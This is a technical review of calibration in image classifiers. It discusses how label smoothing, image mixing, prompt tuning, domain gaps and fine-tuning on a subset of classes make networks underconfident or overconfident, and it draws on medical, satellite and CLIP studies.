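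Hekler and colleagues conclude that newer models' gains in accuracy have come with worse calibration. That would reverse the trend Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021, when the newest models were among the best calibrated. But Hekler and colleagues tested only six models, which is few for such a claim. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares a broad range of image classifiers, found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower calibration error.

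The ConvNeXt result also varies between evaluations. Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% for a ConvNeXt-B, and *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* reports 2.5%. Both networks had the same size and nominally the same pretraining and target data as the one with 9.4%, but their accuracy was 85.5% instead of 86.2%, so the weights or the image preparation must have differed. The architecture alone therefore does not explain the 9.4%.

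#### Measuring the direction

ECE has no sign, which makes underconfidence easy to miss. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, therefore used signed scores, subtracting accuracy from confidence without taking the absolute value. They also counted how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes were underconfident. The last column below combines their averages for underconfident and overconfident classes, assuming that all classes are equally common. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

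| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Underconfident classes | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 83.3 | 2.2 | 48.3 | +1.8 |
| Swin | 84.4 | 8.7 | 85.8 | −8.6 |
| DeiT | 81.3 | 6.4 | 79.6 | −6.4 |
| ConvMixer | 79.3 | 17.4 | 90.4 | −16.4 |

For Swin and DeiT, the signed gap is almost as large as the ECE, so nearly all of their miscalibration is underconfidence. This supports the earlier guess about the Swin-B that Pinto and colleagues tested, which had a very similar accuracy and ECE.

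ConvMixer, a convolutional network, is also underconfident, so the problem is not limited to transformers. It doesn't require transfer either, because the public versions of DeiT and ConvMixer were trained only on ImageNet. Like many recent pretrained networks, both were trained with labels that assign less than 100% probability to any one class.

### How soft labels lower confidence

With ordinary labels, the target for a picture of a cat is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share $\alpha$ from the true class and spreads it over the other classes. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target becomes (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

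The cross-entropy loss for a target $q$ is

$$\ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k,$$

and it is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. In the three-class example, the logits (2.89, 0, 0) achieve this exactly, and larger ones increase the loss. Label smoothing thus puts a limit on the growth of the logits. The loss is the same as it would be, on average, if one training picture in ten had a wrong label.

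The common setting $\alpha = 0.1$ can produce a gap as large as ConvNeXt's. Suppose a network has enough training data to learn the true probability $\pi$ of its predicted class for each picture. With hard labels, it would give $\pi$ as its confidence and be perfectly calibrated. With smoothed labels and 1,000 classes, the confidence that minimises the loss is

$$0.9\,\pi + \frac{0.1\,(1 - \pi)}{999} \approx 0.9\,\pi.$$

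At an accuracy of 86.2%, mean confidence would be about 77.6%, which is 8.6 points lower. The match with ConvNeXt could be a coincidence, because real networks also memorise training images, which raises their confidence on new images, and may have other features that lower it.

Image mixing softens the labels further. Mixup blends two pictures pixel by pixel, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another. Both mix the labels in the same proportion as the pictures. For a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog, the target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If the recipe also smooths the labels across cat, dog and fox as above, the target becomes 0.645 for "cat", 0.305 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox".

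Test pictures are not mixed, so a network could in principle learn to be nearly certain about them. *On Mixup Training* (2019) separates the effect of the pictures from that of the labels by blending pictures as usual but giving each blend the hard label of the picture that contributes more. This did not improve calibration as full mixup did, so the soft labels, rather than the greater variety of pictures, seem to hold confidence down.

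### What is known about the cause

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, the scale and variety of the pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence they found. They did not separate these causes, which they note would take large training experiments. They think training is a more likely cause than architecture, because the underconfidence disappeared when they fine-tuned similar networks on medical images.

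Ao and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the effect of the loss by comparing ResNet-50s trained on Tiny ImageNet with different losses. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network was overconfident on balance and had an ECE of 3.8%. With label smoothing, it was underconfident and had an ECE of 3.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (64.8% and 65.5%). ECE alone shows a small improvement but not the change from overconfidence to underconfidence.

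On CIFAR-10, label smoothing cut ECE from 6.5% to 2.8% but left the network overconfident. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, made the network underconfident on both datasets. The same technique can therefore correct one network and overcorrect another, depending on how overconfident each would be without it.

A model is especially likely to end up underconfident when its recipe combines several methods that lower confidence. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) tested ensembles of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. Averaging the predictions of several networks already lowers confidence where they disagree, and adding label smoothing worsened ECE, most clearly at $\alpha$ of 0.2 or more. Something similar could happen with pretraining if good pretrained features have already brought test accuracy close to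 training accuracy, because soft labels then have less overconfidence to remove.

*Beyond Accuracy* compares training recipes on five sizes of ResNet. Average ECE on ImageNet was 4.0% with standard training, but 8.5% and 10.3% with A1 and A2, two recipes that train for longer and mix images. Changing the recipe can thus more than double ECE with the same architecture. However, these averages don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, and the recipes differ from standard training in too many ways to attribute the increase to image mixing alone.

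Soft labels are the most likely explanation for underconfident ImageNet classifiers, but none of these experiments tested their effect on the pretrained networks in question. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same pretrained ConvNeXt on ImageNet separately with hard labels, label smoothing and image mixing, then compare each model's mean confidence with its accuracy.

### Why corrupted images can seem to improve calibration

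Hekler and colleagues also tested their six classifiers on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. As severity increased, both the older and the current-generation models became less accurate, but ECE rose for the older models and fell for the current-generation ones.

When blur lowers a network's accuracy more than its confidence, the gap between them can shrink if the network started out underconfident. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence on clean pictures. On blurred pictures, its accuracy drops to 74% and its confidence to 71%, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to 3. If a network starts out overconfident, with 82% accuracy and 86% confidence, similar drops to 70% and 80% widen the gap from 4 points to 10.

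ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs collected in the same way as the original test pictures. On this set, ECE again fell for the current-generation models, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, and rose for the older ones, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, ECE rose sharply for the older models and stayed fairly stable for the current-generation ones.

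If the shift is severe enough, accuracy should eventually fall below confidence and ECE should rise again. Pinto and colleagues' results for Swin-B fit this pattern. The table orders their test sets by Swin-B's accuracy and includes ViT-B/16, which started with a very low ECE (all figures are percentages):

| Test set | Swin-B accuracy | Swin-B ECE | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
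| ImageNet | 84.7 | 8.4 | 78.0 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.7 | 4.9 | 66.3 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.6 | 2.2 | 43.2 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.7 | 8.8 | 24.2 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 45.1 | 7.8 | 18.2 | 13.0 |

Swin-B's ECE falls from 8.4% to 2.2% and then rises to about 8% across the test sets, most likely because the model goes from underconfident to overconfident. The test sets differ in more than difficulty, so this comparison is less controlled than one that uses a series of increasing corruptions.

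An underconfident classifier's accuracy can fall somewhat on harder pictures before the classifier becomes overconfident. This may be why Roschewitz and colleagues got the best uncorrected calibration under shift by combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards less certain predictions. But a lower ECE on corrupted pictures does not mean that the network's confidence responds to the corruption by the right amount. Fitting a temperature on clean pictures removes the underconfidence and the protection it gives.

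#### The cost of caution

Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable to overconfidence in medicine. Ao and colleagues stress its cost in experts' time.

If underconfidence is uniform, lowering the threshold for referral or applying temperature scaling can reduce this problem. Label smoothing can also make a model's uncertainty a poorer guide to which predictions are wrong, which is harder to correct. Ao and colleagues ranked test pictures by uncertainty and removed the most uncertain ones. The ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had the highest accuracy on the full Tiny ImageNet test set, but it fell behind after they removed only 5% of the pictures.

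### Adapting a vision transformer with a few pictures

The gaps on ImageNet are small compared with those that Pandey, Pyakurel and Yu, in *Be Confident in What You Know* (2024), found after parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They started from a ViT pretrained on labelled pictures and adapted it to four datasets with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 training pictures per class. Their main method was visual prompt tuning, with a new final layer trained alongside the prompts. Each run lasted 50 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. These are the averages over five runs, in percent:

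| Dataset | Accuracy, 1 picture | ECE, 1 picture | Accuracy, 5 pictures | ECE, 5 pictures | Accuracy, 20 pictures | ECE, 20 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 25.5 | 92.7 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.6 | 39.3 | 76.8 | 51.7 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Food101 | 35.7 | 26.3 | 65.6 | 42.4 | 74.9 | 46.0 |
| Flowers102 | 88.2 | 61.0 | 97.4 | 47.2 | 98.4 | 42.5 |

The reliability diagrams show severe underconfidence at almost every confidence level, although a large network trained on so few pictures might be expected to be overconfident. With 20 pictures per class, the CIFAR-100 classifier was right 82.6% of the time, but its mean confidence was only about 34%. A hospital that accepted only predictions with confidence above 0.95 would have to check almost everything by hand.

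Using more pictures lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 and Flowers102. On the other two datasets, ECE was higher with 20 pictures than with one because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Two other parameter-efficient methods had the same problem. With ten pictures per class on CIFAR-100, ECE was 47.0% for adapters (small trainable modules added to the network) and 33.6% for training only the network's bias terms and final layer.

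#### Too little evidence for every class

To find out why, Pandey and colleagues replaced the softmax with an evidential output. This gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$, here the exponential of its logit, and computes

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} (e_j + 1)}.$$

The added 1 is a prior that is the same for every class. If the network produces little evidence, the prior dominates and the probabilities stay nearly equal. Vacuity is $K$ divided by the sum in the denominator, which is the fraction of that sum that comes from the prior.

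For one correctly classified CIFAR-100 image, vacuity was 0.875 and confidence only 0.025. The 100 classes together had about 14 units of evidence, compared with 100 from the prior. The correct class had more evidence than any other, so the prediction was right, but the prior kept confidence low.

Pandey and colleagues compare the network to an expert who becomes cautious outside their own field. In their account, the network gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and learns little from the new pictures, but the adapted network's predictions don't rely enough on that earlier knowledge. The evidence scores fit the second half of this account, but they mostly restate the problem, because they show that the outputs are too small without explaining why training left them small.

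Scarce data cannot be the whole reason. Pandey and colleagues also trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set, which has 500 images per class, and the network was still underconfident. Training on the full set should have made it more confident, because enlarging the weights of a trainable final layer can by itself lower the loss. If a network remains this underconfident, its loss is probably not close to the minimum.

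The underconfidence may therefore come from the optimisation. A new final layer usually starts by giving nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so its logits have to grow before it can be confident. With one image per class on CIFAR-100 and batches of 64, 50 epochs give only about 100 updates. The full training set gives about 39,000, so a shortage of updates cannot explain the underconfidence there. A low learning rate or a strong penalty on large weights could explain it in both cases. Training losses for several learning rates and penalties would settle the question.

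### The remedy and its resemblance to temperature scaling

Pandey and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first, called base-rate adjustment, replaces the equal prior with one that favours the classes with more evidence. The 1 added to $e_k$ becomes

$$K \left( \frac{e_k - e_{\min}}{e_{\min}} \right)^m,$$

where $e_{\min}$ is the smallest evidence for any class and $m$ is a number chosen on held-out pictures. Take three classes with evidence of 2, 1 and 0.5. With the equal prior, the totals are 3, 2 and 1.5, so confidence is 0.46. With $m = 1$, they become 11, 4 and 0.5, and confidence rises to 0.71. With $m = 2$, it rises to 0.87. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy does not change.

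On CIFAR-100 with one image per class, this lowered the evidential network's ECE from 49.9% to 7.7%. The best $m$ was 1.5. At $m = 3$, the network was overconfident, with an ECE of 27.1%.

This method is close to temperature scaling. Evidence is the exponential of the logit, so when $e_k$ is much larger than $e_{\min}$, the new prior is roughly proportional to $e^{m z_k}$. If the prior also outweighs the original evidence, the result is nearly a softmax with temperature $1/m$. Both methods fit one number on held-out images to spread the class probabilities further apart.

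The second part is an ensemble of three adapted networks. They start from different random weights, and each has a different penalty on evidence for wrong classes, which makes their mistakes less alike. Averaging their predictions can also reduce overconfidence that remains after the base-rate adjustment. The table compares both parts with ordinary temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 (ECE in percent):

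| Method | 1 picture | 2 pictures | 5 pictures | 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.3 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.2 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Base-rate adjustment | 7.7 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Base-rate adjustment and ensemble | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error and does about as well as the base-rate adjustment. This suggests that the logits were mainly too small, whereas much overconfidence comes from logits growing too large. The ensemble lowers ECE slightly more and also raises accuracy with one image per class, from 48.6% for the standard network to 52.3%. However, it requires training and running three networks, so a fairer comparison would be with an ensemble of three ordinary networks with temperature scaling.

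All these corrections use two held-out pictures per class. With one training picture per class, the held-out set is twice as large as the training set, and someone with so little data might prefer to train on all of it.

### When confidence ends up too low or too high

The same number of training pictures can leave a model underconfident or overconfident, depending on the tuning method. Pandey and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on the same 100 CIFAR-100 pictures made the ViT overconfident, with 25.8% accuracy and an ECE of 11.8%. Its mean confidence was therefore about 38%, compared with 9% after prompt tuning, while its accuracy was only about half that of the prompt-tuned network. Updating all the weights replaced underconfidence with overconfidence by both raising confidence and lowering accuracy.

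Training few weights does not always lead to underconfidence. When Pandey and colleagues adapted CLIP to CIFAR-100 with one image per class, prompt tuning gave an ECE of only 9.1%, and adapters gave 22.5%, mostly from overconfidence. CLIP needs no new final layer, so its logits start at a useful scale. This may explain why its results differ from those of the earlier network, though the two were also pretrained differently.

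Some methods for adapting CLIP limit how much training can change the model. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports that KgCoOp, a version of CoOp that keeps the learned prompts close to the original text, makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for training. Accuracy on those classes improves, but the restriction may prevent confidence from rising with it.

The effect of longer training depends on the loss. With hard labels, the logits can keep growing, so an underconfident network should become better calibrated and eventually overconfident, unless a penalty on large weights prevents this. Soft labels limit how confident the network becomes on the training images, so longer training is unlikely to remove the underconfidence. One could test this by training a few-shot ViT and a label-smoothed ConvNeXt for longer and recording their mean confidence and accuracy.

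## When the target images differ from the pretraining images

Many networks are pretrained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on very different images, such as X-rays or satellite images. The difference between the pretraining images and the target-task images is called the domain gap, and it exists before fine-tuning starts. Distribution shift occurs later, when the classifier is used on images that differ from those it was fine-tuned on.

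A domain gap and a distribution shift can each occur without the other. If a hospital fine-tunes an ImageNet network on its own retina photographs and uses it only with the same camera, there is a wide domain gap but no distribution shift. A network trained only on ImageNet photographs and then used to classify sketches faces a distribution shift but no domain gap. The distinction matters because held-out images from the target task reveal any miscalibration that the domain gap causes, and a correction fitted on them can reduce it. Those images can't show how calibration will change if the hospital later buys a different camera.

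Blood-cell images show how different the two problems can be. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) froze 15 networks, including blood-cell specialists, CLIP and an ImageNet ResNet-50. They trained a linear probe on each to sort white blood cells into five classes, using images from one type of scanner. ECE was 0.4% on held-out images from the same source. It averaged 35% on three datasets from other equipment, where the probes assigned high confidence to wrong predictions. A temperature fitted on the original source lowered this average only to 32%, while one fitted on labelled images from the new equipment lowered it to 7%.

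The 0.4% does not prove that a domain gap is harmless, because the task was very easy on the original scanner. Even the ImageNet ResNet-50 was right about 98% of the time there, which leaves little room for overconfidence.

Pretraining on images closer to the target images did not prevent the failure on other equipment either. DinoBloom-L, one of the specialized blood-cell models, was pretrained on images from all three of the other datasets, but its probe was trained on labels from only one source. On the dataset with the largest shift, it ranked tenth of 15 in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, behind three versions of the general-purpose DINOv2.

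### An early qualification

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2019 that pretraining improves calibration. In response, Mohta and Raffel (2021) showed in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models* that this benefit shrinks when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks come from different domains. They call this difference "domain shift", while this report calls it the domain gap. The 2019 experiments were unlikely to detect the effect because ImageNet, Places365 and CIFAR all consist of everyday photographs.

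If pretraining improves calibration mainly by raising test accuracy, the benefit should be smaller for tissue samples, where features learned from photographs of dogs and cars should help less.

A smaller benefit from pretraining does not imply harm, though, and later evidence on medical images is mixed. On retina photographs, Sambyal and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining made ResNets more accurate but not clearly better calibrated. In a comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues that included four medical tasks, foundation models kept an advantage over networks trained from scratch. Foundation models learn from far more varied images than those in ImageNet, so the difference between pretraining and target images may matter less for them.

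### Fine-tuning ImageNet networks on medical images

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner fine-tuned a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a BEiT on four medical datasets. The datasets are 780 ultrasound images of benign and malignant breast lesions, more than 5,500 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, 10,015 skin photographs in seven classes, and 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina in four classes.

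Hekler and colleagues gave each network a new final layer and trained only that layer for several epochs. They then trained the whole network, with smaller learning rates for the early layers than for the late ones. They chose the learning rates and the length of both phases by cross-validation on the training images, selecting for accuracy.

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, had lower ECE than the two transformers on all four datasets. They were also more accurate. On ImageNet, by contrast, the ViT had been much better calibrated than the ConvNeXt.

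Hekler and colleagues offer three reasons for the result: convolutions pick up patterns at several scales, their ability to detect edges and textures carries over from ImageNet, and their focus on local detail suits standardised medical pictures. The study does not test whether removing any of these properties worsens calibration. All three are also reasons to expect better accuracy. If the convolutional networks made fewer mistakes at similar confidence, they would have a lower ECE without estimating their uncertainty any better.

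The training procedure could matter too, since one architecture may have trained for longer than another. Chance is also a problem for breast ultrasound, because a test set of a fifth of the 780 images would put only about ten predictions in each of the study's 15 bins. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 7% if every confidence were 0.9. The agreement across four datasets makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole pattern, but it doesn't help much in estimating the size of the difference for breast ultrasound.

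The study includes no networks trained from scratch, so the reversal from ImageNet cannot show that the domain gap damaged the transformers' calibration. A ViT trained from random weights on 780 ultrasound images might well have been worse calibrated than the fine-tuned one. The medical tasks also differ from ImageNet in the number of classes, the number of images and the training recipe. Tao and colleagues found that calibration rankings changed even between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the ranking could change on medical images even without a domain gap. The experiments do confirm that, for medical images, calibration on ImageNet is a poor guide to calibration after fine-tuning.

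#### Corrupted skin images

Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 artificial corruptions to the skin photographs, each at five severity levels. Some were general, such as noise and blur, while others imitated problems specific to skin photography, such as black corners or printed characters in the picture.

ECE rose with the error rate for all four architectures, whereas on ImageNet the ECE of ConvNeXt and BEiT had fallen as corruption became more severe. BEiT's accuracy and calibration worsened least on the skin images, but ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE under corruption.

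Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness seen on ImageNet comes from training, particularly from extensive pretraining on similar images. The claim about training is persuasive, since the same architectures behaved differently after different training. The role of similar images is less certain, because fine-tuning itself may explain the change. Initial underconfidence had protected ConvNeXt and BEiT on ImageNet, and fine-tuning on the skin images removed it. Fine-tuning could do the same on any dataset, including one that closely resembles ImageNet. Fine-tuning the same ConvNeXt on ordinary photographs, with the recipe used for the medical images, would show whether the difference between the pretraining and target images plays any part.

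### Pretraining on medical images

If the domain gap hurts calibration, pretraining on images from the target domain should help. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) tested this with linear probes on nine medical datasets. The general networks were DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled web images, and a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k with labels. The study also tested BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million images and captions in scientific articles, so it is medical but not specialised in one type of image.

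For each kind of image there were also two specialised networks. The table includes the one whose pretraining most resembled DINOv2's: a version of RETFound for the retina, UNI for tissue and Rad-DINO for chest X-rays. Comparing these with DINOv2 keeps the pretraining method roughly constant while the images change. The figures are ECE in percent, before any correction:

| Dataset | ImageNet-21k | DINOv2 | BiomedCLIP | Specialised |
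|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (four classes) | 7.5 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| IDRiD (retina) | 11.5 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| APTOS2019 (retina) | 12.4 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| CRC100K (bowel tissue) | 19.9 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| TCGA (many cancers) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| BraTS-Path (brain tumours) | 13.8 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| RSNA (chest X-ray) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| POLCOVID (chest X-ray) | 22.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
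| COVID-Rad (chest X-ray) | 7.9 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The specialised network had a lower ECE than DINOv2 on eight of the nine datasets. It had a lower ECE than BiomedCLIP on only five, so broad medical pretraining did nearly as well. Huang and Razavian suggest that the exception on TCGA may have occurred because UNI's pretraining images differ from that dataset. UNI learned from 100 million tissue images from two Boston hospitals, so even pretraining images of the right kind can differ from the target images.

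Better accuracy may explain much of the advantage. On CRC100K, accuracy was 69.0% for the ImageNet-21k probe, 84.8% for DINOv2 and 86.8% for UNI. If all three are overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 89%, 91% and 90%. The probes would then be almost equally confident and differ mainly in accuracy. Specialised pretraining still produces the more trustworthy classifier here, but it seems to do so by raising accuracy closer to confidence.

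The networks differ in more than their pretraining images. Huang and Razavian describe them all as ViT-Large, but the published BiomedCLIP and Rad-DINO are the smaller ViT-Base. The ImageNet-21k network, which had the highest ECE on most datasets, is the only one that learned from class labels. Huang and Razavian attribute its poor calibration to supervised pretraining, but it could also be because the network saw roughly a tenth as many images as DINOv2.

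#### A low ECE from an uninformative network

An older version of RETFound, which learned by filling in hidden parts of retina photographs, had the lowest ECE on two of the retina datasets (4.4% on the four-class one and 4.8% on IDRiD), but it also had the worst Brier scores of all the networks on both (0.67 and 0.73). Its low ECE is therefore not strong evidence for pretraining in the target domain.

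A simple calculation shows how bad they are. In the four-class training set, half of the images are normal and each of three diseases accounts for a sixth. If the test set has the same mix, a classifier that gives every image exactly these proportions has a Brier score of

$$1 - \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \right)^2 - 3 \left( \tfrac{1}{6} \right)^2 \approx 0.67.$$

The probe on RETFound did no better than this. On IDRiD, the same calculation gives 0.74, almost exactly the probe's score. The probe was well calibrated because it had learned little beyond how common each class is. The newer RETFound in the table had a higher ECE on both datasets but better Brier scores, 0.52 and 0.62, and would be the more useful classifier.

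#### After correction

Huang and Razavian also conclude that temperature scaling does not remove the differences between networks with different pretraining, but some of their numbers cannot support this. For DINOv2 on APTOS2019, they report that the Brier score rose from 0.36 to 0.67 after temperature scaling and that the average accuracy per class fell from 60.4% to 51.1%. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so the numbers after scaling must come from a different probe.

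On the tissue datasets, where there is no such obvious break, the differences were much smaller. ECE on CRC100K was 8.2% for the ImageNet-21k network, 4.5% for DINOv2 and 3.7% for UNI. On BraTS-Path, DINOv2 and UNI were within 0.2 points of each other. The ImageNet-21k network was still the worst calibrated on both datasets, which supports the conclusion for that network but not for general pretraining as a whole.

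Medical images vary widely, so pretraining on one kind may not improve calibration on another. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compares vision-language models on retina photographs, among other images. Without additional calibration measures, CLIP with a ResNet-50 had an average ECE of 4.4% on four diabetic retinopathy datasets, while a version of MedCLIP had 6.7%. MedCLIP learned from chest X-rays and radiology reports, which are not obviously closer to retina photographs than CLIP's web images are. The two networks also have different architectures, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of the pretraining data.

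### Pretraining on satellite images

Satellite images give a different result. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a separate study from the 2025 one with the same main title, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on natural images. They froze the networks and trained linear probes on four tasks, such as recognising types of land use. Their baseline was a network of random convolutional filters with no pretraining.

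They then simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. The table gives average ECE in percent on clean images and at the middle level:

| Test images | Satellite pretraining | Natural-image pretraining | Random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Clouds | 40 | 24 | 65 |
| Sensor noise | 69 | 43 | 92 |
| Motion blur | 17 | 7 | 17 |

On clean images, pretraining in the target domain made no meaningful difference to ECE and little difference to accuracy (84.7% against 83.9%). This fits the idea that closing a domain gap improves calibration mainly where it improves accuracy. Perhaps satellite pictures are similar enough to photographs for general features to work well.

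The random filters had almost the same ECE on clean images, although their accuracy was only 73.9%. A suitably regularised linear probe can apparently be well calibrated on poor features, as long as the test images resemble the training images. Here the main benefit of pretraining on clean images was accuracy.

The satellite networks were worse calibrated than the natural-image networks for every corruption and at every severity, and they erred toward overconfidence. Lower accuracy does not explain this well, since on average the satellite networks were only slightly less accurate on corrupted images. Even at the middle severity, mean accuracy across all the networks was 34% under clouds and 15% under sensor noise, so confidence would have had to fall a long way to match it.

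#### Features that hardly move

Lehmann and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' features. They measured how well a set of images keeps its arrangement in feature space after corruption, with 1 meaning no change. The satellite networks averaged 0.82 and the natural-image networks 0.61. When corruption moved an image's features, confidence tended to fall more in the natural-image networks than in the satellite networks. Wrong predictions made with confidence above 0.9 after a large movement accounted for 14% of all predictions by the satellite networks and 6% by the natural-image networks.

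Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that satellite pretraining makes features insensitive to disturbances such as clouds. The probe would then receive much the same features from a cloudy image as from a clear one and stay confident, even though details it needs are missing. Panopticon, a network pretrained on satellite images, also had stable features but made the fewest of these confident errors, so stable features alone are not enough to cause the problem.

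The cause may be something other than the pretraining images. Natural-image recipes often blur pictures and alter their colours during training, while many of the satellite recipes mostly crop, flip and mask them. Networks trained on blurred pictures could respond better to blur, whatever the pictures show. The two groups of networks also differ in architecture and size.

Tests with simulated corruptions may also miss problems caused by real equipment. In the blood-cell experiments, artificial changes of stain and colour hardly affected DinoBloom, but it failed on images from a different scanner. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the largest measurable change between scanners was a shift in the average value of each feature.

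## Confidence on classes left out of fine-tuning

People who fine-tune a classifier often have labelled pictures for only some of the classes they need. A wildlife group might adapt a general classifier to its own cameras using pictures of 50 common species and still want it to recognise the rare ones. Good calibration on held-out pictures of the common species doesn't show that the classifier is well calibrated on the rare ones.

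### How fine-tuning on some classes suppresses the others

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, studied this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on half of the classes in ImageNet-R and, separately, on half of the classes in a set of ImageNet sketches. They then tested it on all the classes in the same style. The table gives average accuracy over the two datasets, in percent:

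| Classifier | Trained classes | Left-out classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 |
| Constant from average logit gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 |
| Constant from simulated left-out classes | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| Best constant, chosen on the test images | 73.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

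Fine-tuning improved the network's features even for the left-out classes, although the drop from 23.8% to 3.5% looks like forgetting. To test the features alone, Mai and colleagues averaged them over some labelled pictures of each class and assigned every test picture to the class with the nearest average. Accuracy on the left-out classes was 32.5% with the original features and 50.5% with the fine-tuned ones.

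They then split the probability of a left-out class into two factors. If $U$ is the set of left-out classes and $c$ is one of them,

$$p_c = \Bigl( \sum_{j \in U} p_j \Bigr) \times \frac{p_c}{\sum_{j \in U} p_j}.$$

The sum in brackets is the probability that the picture shows any left-out class, and the fraction is the probability of $c$ given that it does. During fine-tuning the sum shrank, but the fraction stayed reliable. When the network had to choose only among the left-out classes, its accuracy rose in the first epochs and then held steady. In the wildlife example, the network could still tell the rare species apart, but it misclassified nearly all of them as common ones.

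The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit $z_k$ is $p_k - q_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $q_k$ is the target. A left-out class has a target of 0 for every training image, so training always pushes its logit down. Mai and colleagues found that the final layer's weights for the left-out classes all changed in nearly the same direction, which helps explain why the network could still rank these classes against each other.

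#### Two meanings of "calibrated"

One remedy is to add the same constant, $\gamma$, to the logits of all the left-out classes. Suppose a network fine-tuned on classes A and B, but not on C and D, gives a picture of C the logits 5, 1, 4 and 1. It wrongly predicts A with a confidence of 0.71. With $\gamma = 2$, the logits become 5, 1, 6 and 3, and the network correctly predicts C with almost the same confidence, 0.70.

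"Calibrated" in the paper's title therefore means that the logits of the two groups are in balance, not that confidence matches accuracy. Temperature scaling changes only the confidence, so it could not have turned A into C. A network might need both corrections. Mai and colleagues measured accuracy but not ECE, so their results do not show whether the corrected network's confidence matches its accuracy. Before correction, confidence on the left-out classes was almost certainly far too high, since accuracy on them was only about 3.5%.

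Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult without pictures of the left-out classes. One method in the table uses the average gap, on the training pictures, between the logits of the left-out classes and those of the incorrect trained classes. The other treats some trained classes as if they were left out and looks for the constant that balances accuracy between them and the rest. On a benchmark of eight other datasets, this second method overcorrected. Accuracy on the trained classes fell from 86.4% to 47.1%, and overall accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 62.8% without correction.

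### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and texts into vectors of the same length. Pretraining taught them to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and compares the picture's vector $v$ with each text's vector $t_k$:

$$z_k = \tau \cos(v, t_k)$$

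The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The multiplier $\tau$ is usually 100, which makes confidence very sensitive to small differences. With cosines of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, the logits are 30, 28 and 25 and the confidence is 0.88. If the two lower cosines each drop by 0.01, the confidence rises to 0.95.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, because adding a class takes only its name. Prompt tuning keeps this property. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors, shared by all classes, and puts the class name after them. After training, one can add a left-out class by putting its name after the learned vectors. Both encoders stay frozen, so the image's vector never changes, and any change in confidence must come from the text vectors.

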